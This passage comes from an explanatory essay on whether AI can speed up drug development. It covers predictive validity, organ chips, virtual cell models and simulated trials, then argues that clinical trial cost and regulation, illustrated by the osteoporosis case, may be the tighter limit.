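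That is a good result for a preclinical test, but the sample was small. Most of the 27 drugs were harmful, and only harmless drugs can reveal false alarms. Even a perfect score on 27 harmless drugs would not rule out a false-alarm rate of 10%. The paper also includes an estimate that routine use of the chip could be worth more than $3 billion a year to the industry through higher productivity. Scannell was a co-author and worked on that analysis, but most of the other authors were Emulate staff, so the estimate is best read as the company's case for its product.

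Regulators have become more open to such tests. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which became law in December 2022, removed the US legal requirement for animal tests before human trials and allowed companies to submit results from cell assays, organ chips and computer models instead. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibodies. That December, it proposed in draft guidance that developers of some antibodies could shorten or skip long studies in monkeys. In the Reuters article *AI companies run virtual human drug trials*, Beasley (2026) reports that US health regulators announced measures in autumn 2026 to speed up trials. One official said the measures could help open a path for predictive AI in clinical development.

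These changes let companies use better tests where they exist but don't make any test more valid. They also mostly concern safety, and in the study of 640 drugs, a perfect safety test would have prevented at most 17% of the failures.

Efficacy is harder to study on a chip than liver toxicity. Liver damage often begins when a drug harms liver cells directly, and researchers can check a chip against many drugs whose effects are known. A disease such as Alzheimer's develops over decades and involves several kinds of cell, and there are hardly any effective drugs to check a model against. Better models are still needed, because the two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes found in patients, according to Deep Phenotype.

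The most encouraging efficacy results come from cancer. In 2018 Georgios Vlachogiannis and colleagues grew organoids from patients' gastrointestinal tumours and compared the organoids' responses to drugs with the patients' own. The organoid tests identified every patient who responded and 93% of the cases where the drug failed. But the study was small, and predicting which patients an existing drug will help is easier than predicting whether a new drug will help anyone. Tumour organoids are also grown from the diseased cells, which is seldom possible for diseases of the brain or the immune system.

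### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a machine-learning model meant to predict how cells respond to drugs, genetic changes or other interventions. To make the training data, researchers switch off different genes in different cells, or treat cells with different drugs, then measure which genes each cell turns up or down. The model learns to predict those changes. Its developers hope it will eventually predict responses that nobody has measured, including those of diseased tissue that is hard to get from living patients. If it could, AI would itself raise predictive validity, rather than relying on biologists to do so.

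The datasets are growing quickly. A landmark screen in 2022 covered 2.5 million cells from two cell lines. By 2026 Xaira Therapeutics had measured 25.6 million cells in 16 biological settings, and the public Tahoe-100M dataset covers about 1,100 drug treatments in 50 cancer cell lines. Deep Phenotype points out that these datasets are still a tiny sample of human biology. Switching off each gene once in each of a few hundred cell types would take around ten million experiments, about a thousand times as many as researchers have done, even without varying dose, timing or disease.

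In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven of these deep-learning models, including five large pretrained ones, on predicting the effects of altering two genes at once. None beat a baseline that added together the effects of altering each gene alone. For genes that had not been altered in the training data, the models did not consistently predict the effects of altering them better than a simple linear model or even the average of the training data.

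Later work is more favourable to deep models, so the 2025 result no longer describes the whole field. Researchers at Shift Bioscience argued that the usual scores were poorly calibrated, and found that deep models beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated ones. Xaira's X-Cell model, trained on the company's new data, reportedly generalised to a type of human immune cell it had not been trained on. But all of these benchmarks measure how well a model predicts gene activity in cells, whereas a drug company needs to know what happens in patients.

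Getting from one to the other means multiplying correlations, as with IsoDDE's predictions of binding. The figures that follow are illustrative calculations, not published estimates. Suppose a virtual cell predicts a cell assay's results with a correlation of 0.9, the assay correlates with patient benefit at 0.3, and the model has no other information about patients. Its predictive validity is then:

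0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

A perfect simulation of the assay would have a predictive validity of only 0.3, the same as the assay itself. It might still be useful, because it would cost much less than laboratory work and could test far more compounds, but it would rank them no better. The one exception is a model trained on many runs of a noisy assay, which can average out random variation and so do slightly better than any single run.

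### Simulated trials

A model with data from patients can get past this limit, and several companies say they have one. BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up, uses DNA sequencing data to simulate patients who meet a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. Beasley reports that by October it had been right about five of six. It correctly predicted that Novartis' muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran would fail, though Novartis' chief executive had expected the drug to reach $5 billion in yearly sales.

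Forecasts made in advance are much better evidence than simulations of old trials, but six forecasts are very few. Coin tosses would get at least five of the six right about 11% of the time. If the weak benefit of the heart drug Wainua counts as a failure, predicting failure every time would have got four right. The simulator's only wrong forecast was that pelacarsen would succeed. The company's co-founder said afterwards that "we got the mechanism wrong", because the model did not account for inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein.

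BioinvestGPT also predicts that Biogen's litifilimab will fail in two Phase III lupus trials and that zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis pill, will fail in Phase II for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Results are due by the end of 2026. The lupus forecast would be less impressive if correct, because regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for the disease and, as a Biogen executive pointed out, a model trained on that history is likely to predict failure anyway. The zasocitinib forecasts are more interesting because the drug worked well in psoriasis and Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, says he has "immense confidence" in the mechanism. He also noted that human genetics had pointed to the drug's target.

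### Combining tests that fail in different ways

Researchers can also improve prediction without finding any single good test, by averaging the results of several weak ones. This works better than using them one after another, because a good candidate can survive one bad score. How much it helps depends on whether the tests make the same mistakes. If *n* tests each have validity *r*, and every pair of tests has a correlation of *c*, then:

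validity of the average = *r* × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*))

The table applies this formula to tests with a validity of 0.3. Tests with independent errors still have a correlation of 0.09 with each other, because they all partly track patient benefit.

| Number of tests averaged | Validity if errors are independent | Validity if tests correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
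| 12 | 0.74 | 0.33 |

Four tests with independent errors are much better than one, but going from four to a dozen helps little if the tests are similar. AI could help a great deal by combining sources that are likely to err in different ways, such as genetic evidence, patient records and organoid results. Another model trained on the same cell lines would add very little.

Scannell jokingly calls this principle "uncorrelated wrongness", and it is why he co-founded Etheros, whose compounds imitate an enzyme that removes superoxide, a damaging form of oxygen. Laura Dugan, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt, had spent 25 years testing the technology, and Scannell was struck by positive results from 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies in mice, rats, pigs and macaques. The studies covered conditions including crushed spinal cords, inherited ALS and normal ageing. He told Lubroth that models of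 neurodegeneration are typically wrong, but that these should fail to match humans for different reasons.

The argument is reasonable, though Scannell has a financial stake in it and the errors may be less independent than they look. The studies came from one research programme and tested the same technology, and all the animals lacked whatever is unique to human neurodegeneration. If the 12 tests each had a validity of 0.3 and correlated with one another at 0.3, their average would have a validity of about 0.5. That would be better than any single test, but well below the 0.74 they would reach if their errors were fully independent.

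## The case that clinical trials are the tighter limit

Better prediction would help companies choose drugs, but they would still have to prove in clinical trials that each one works, which can take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Optimists about AI expect trials to shrink as drugs improve, while others think trials will become the main obstacle.

### What Amodei expects

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress the next 50–100 years of biological progress into 5–10 years, starting once millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner can work on long projects. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, happen about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology, and that AI could make them happen at least ten times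 as often. A few talented people make most of these discoveries, often years after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool.

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to measure its benefit. The standard formula for a trial comparing two groups supports him:

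patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups, a trial needs about 400 patients per group, while a difference of 0.8 takes only 25. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs going through trials at once.

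He concedes that cells, animals and people take time to respond, that some experiments must wait for the results of others, and that trial rules add delay, so he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in one year. He also hopes that AI will produce more accurate animal and cell models, which would improve predictive validity as Scannell wants.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Amodei on trials in February 2026. Amodei replied that they would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then assumed for the sake of argument that they would take a year. Some people in the later debate attributed the one-year figure to Amodei, though it does match the estimate in his essay.

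In the same interview, Amodei worried that new drugs would overwhelm the approval process. He developed the point in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), where he wrote that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose in place of some experiments.

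### Why a good drug can still have a slow trial

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replied to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She argues that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate variables. Better design can raise the chance of success, but even for a good drug, speed depends on how quickly staff can recruit patients, ship temperature-sensitive vials and satisfy regulators, and on how long they must follow patients to see a result.

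A reader of Asimov Press, which published her essay, objected that if every patient with a chronic disease became healthy within months, nobody would need 15 more years of study. That is probably right for drugs that reverse an illness, but less so for preventive drugs, because someone who hasn't yet had a stroke looks much the same with or without the drug. Ageing is the extreme case, since a trial that measures deaths might have to follow many people for decades.

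Teslo also thinks slow trials influence which diseases companies work on. She cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and private research investment was 112% higher for blood cancers. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7–23%. The two groups differ in other ways, so the endpoints may not explain the whole investment gap.

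### Osteoporosis as a test

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that makes bones break easily, mostly in women after the menopause. Rats are a good preclinical model for it because they lose bone much as these women do when their ovaries are removed, and their response to a drug predicts the response in patients. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. If poor models were the only obstacle, many companies should be developing osteoporosis drugs.

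She blames the cost of Phase III trials. Fractures are uncommon even among high-risk patients, so a trial typically follows 10,000–16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Dennis Black, who co-led a project to shorten these trials, agrees. He told AuntMinnie that developing new therapies had become "just not feasible" for companies (*FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials*).

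The success rate is less certain than it appears. Pharmaceutical Technology cites a rate of 83% for postmenopausal osteoporosis from the data firm GlobalData, but it gives 67% for osteoporosis as a whole, which is much closer to the average. GlobalData also tracks copies of biological drugs that are already known to work, which could raise the rate. Pharmaceutical Technology reports more than 50 active drug programmes for the postmenopausal disease, so the earlier pipeline has many candidates.

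A high Phase III success rate is also weak evidence for the rat model, because by that stage a company can already have measured bone density in patients and may have dropped most of the drugs that would fail. The FDA also doesn't rely on the rat alone. Its guidance generally recommends bone studies in a second, larger animal, such as a sheep or monkey, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

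Companies have other reasons to stay away from osteoporosis. Effective drugs already exist, and several are cheap generics. *Breakthrough set to accelerate osteoporosis drug development*, from the University of Sheffield, points out that doctors often miss the disease or leave it untreated. Use of the existing drugs has halved since 2008 because patients fear very rare side effects. Existing drugs also make new trials harder. *Treatment-Related Changes in Total Hip Bone Mineral Density Are Applicable to Trials* (2025) notes that ethics may require researchers to compare a new drug with an existing treatment. The difference between the groups is then smaller, so the trial has to be larger.

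This history closely matches Scannell and Bosley's account of why good models fall out of use. The osteoporosis case shows that a valid model isn't enough to attract investment, but we can't use it to separate the effect of trial costs from that of cheap competitors.

Amodei could reply that a much better drug would need a smaller trial. Suppose 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year. A placebo-controlled trial would need about 4,800 people for three years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in fractures, but only about 560 to detect a 70% reduction. But only 280 of those 560 would take the drug. If none of them had a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90. Regulators would probably want more safety data for a drug that millions of healthy-looking people might take for years.

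### Bone density as a shortcut

A surrogate endpoint can shorten trials even when the drug isn't exceptional. In December 2025 the FDA agreed to let drug developers use hip bone density as a substitute for fractures in trials of postmenopausal women at risk. The SABRE project, which Black co-led, worked for 12 years to get that decision, using data from 52 randomised trials and more than 160,000 patients. Teslo says it was held up because the trial data were scattered across companies, nobody had much reason to pay for something every competitor could use, and the regulatory path was long and opaque, not because of the science. *Proxy Praxis*, from the think tank IFP, reports that the formal process took nine years and that no other surrogate endpoint has completed it.

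Most of the saving will probably come from smaller trials, because the new trials will still measure the change in bone density over 24 months, and fracture trials took two to five years. The decision will also help test Teslo's explanation. Companies should start more osteoporosis programmes over the next few years if the cost of trials kept them away, but few will if cheap generics were the main reason.

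A drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. This happened with bone density in a four-year trial that Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published in 1990. Sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by about a third, but women who took it had about as many spinal fractures as those on placebo, and more fractures elsewhere. More recently, pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) without preventing heart attacks.

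SABRE's researchers tried to guard against this by checking that the link held for drugs that work in different ways. It could still fail for a drug with a new mechanism. In Scannell's terms, a surrogate is another test with its own predictive validity, and relying on a fast surrogate that predicts poorly would repeat in patients the mistake he sees in the use of mice.

### What small trials can teach

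Teslo argues that large trials mainly confirm whether a drug works, while small early trials can also help researchers understand the disease. Her example in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient, engineer them to recognise a cancer and return them to the blood.

The first versions of the engineered cells killed tumour cells in the laboratory but had no lasting effect in patients. In trials that usually had fewer than ten patients, researchers tracked the engineered cells in the blood and found that they could recognise and kill cancer but soon disappeared. The next versions carried a second activation signal. In 2011 Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that a very small dose of the new cells had multiplied more than a thousandfold in a leukaemia patient and lasted for months.

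Kymriah, the treatment that came out of this work, is also a strong example for Amodei's argument. In its Phase II trial, 82% of treated children and young adults with relapsed or resistant leukaemia went into complete remission. About 55–60% survived for five years, compared with 10–20% before Kymriah. The FDA approved it in 2017 based on that trial, without waiting for Phase III.

But nearly two decades of clinical studies came first. It is hard to say whether a very capable AI could have skipped most of them. Immunologists already knew that T cells need a second signal, so a better reader of the literature might have included it from the start. The success of such a small dose, though, surprised even the people who designed the cells.

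Teslo and Scannell agree about much of this, and they co-wrote an essay arguing that more efficient and informative trials are essential to reversing Eroom's law. Both think cells and animals are imperfect guides to human disease. By Scannell's reasoning, a small, well-measured human trial has high validity but very low throughput. Making such trials cheaper would let researchers use their best test more often, and in his 2016 model, extra throughput helps most when validity is already high. Teslo adds that AI models need human data from these trials to design better candidates, so slow trials also limit the models.

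Critics of the joint essay said that easier trials would turn biotechnology into a casino and expose patients to more harmful drugs. Teslo replies that the odds aren't fixed, because what researchers learn from one trial can improve the next. The development of CAR-T supports her argument, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, and its developers measured a great deal in each patient. If a company gave a drug to 30 people, saw no benefit and filed the results away, the critics would have a point. Scannell told Lubroth that something like a gold rush has already happened in oncology. High prices drew in so much money that many drug candidates are now aimed at a few targets, and he thinks failure rates may have risen as a result. Cheaper trials could have the same effect outside oncology unless companies also share what they learn.

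### Reforms to early trials

Teslo sees Australia as a model for early trials. Most can begin there once an ethics committee has approved their science and safety. The researchers notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop a trial but doesn't repeat the committee's review. In the United States, a first trial in people usually needs both an ethics board's approval and an application to the FDA. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

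Australia also allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials. Elsewhere, researchers often have to meet the standards for mass-produced medicines, which can push the cost of treating a handful of patients into the millions. Australia's approach raises a safety concern because the national regulator may not examine a drug before the first person takes it. Teslo proposes making notification the default for most small-molecule drugs and letting the FDA intervene in high-risk cases, such as new gene therapies.

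In 2026 the FDA took some steps to help companies start human trials sooner. In June, its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* clarified which manufacturing data a company needs before its first human trial, because some had been submitting too much. The agency estimated that companies could save 6 to 12 months. In September it opened applications for a pilot in which outside research institutions help companies prepare their requests to begin human trials. FDA staff will review each part of a request as it arrives, which should reveal problems sooner.

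The pilot is much more limited than Australia's scheme, because the FDA keeps its 30-day review and can still block a trial. It has no results yet, and *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (BioCentury, 2026) reported that the first submissions would come in 2027. Before the final design came out, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (FDA Law Blog) asked how the agency would handle conflicts of interest, and whether the extra meetings would save work or only move it earlier.

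These changes mostly affect the months before the first dose, whereas later trials take most of the time and money. The FDA is testing a change that applies after dosing begins. ABC News reported in April that officials would follow results from an AstraZeneca trial and an Amgen trial as they came in (*FDA set to pilot test real-time tracking of clinical trials*, 2026). This could shorten the wait between stages, but patients would still need the same treatment and follow-up.

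AI may not help much with running clinical trials. Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that he fears it will be used for statistics and regulatory paperwork. The larger job is negotiating with hundreds or thousands of hospitals, enrolling patients at each and monitoring the data.

### Engineering problems and sociotechnical ones

Scannell thinks AI in drug research is mostly a "sociotechnical" problem, and that much of the optimism about it comes from treating it as a "technoscientific" one. He calls the wilder forecasts "just preposterous". The distinction comes from Fred Steward, who studies innovation. Engineers can solve a technoscientific problem if they have enough money, as they did with the Apollo moon landings. A sociotechnical problem needs technology, business and regulation to change together over many years, as they did when refrigeration spread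 through the food supply.

The approval of bone density as an endpoint fits his description. Doctors could already measure it, but researchers still needed 12 years to gather companies' data and satisfy the regulator. Scannell also expects market reactions that a purely technical forecast would miss. If AI makes candidates cheap while trials stay expensive, the companies that can afford large trials may take most of the profit, and the system may produce little more than before.

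Scannell likes Shaywitz's analogy with American factories. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the belts and shafts that carried power to the workers. Productivity barely improved until they rebuilt the factories over the next 20 or 30 years to deliver power directly to each workstation. He suspects that many biotech companies that call themselves AI-native have only replaced the engine, and that nobody yet knows what the rebuilt factory will look like.
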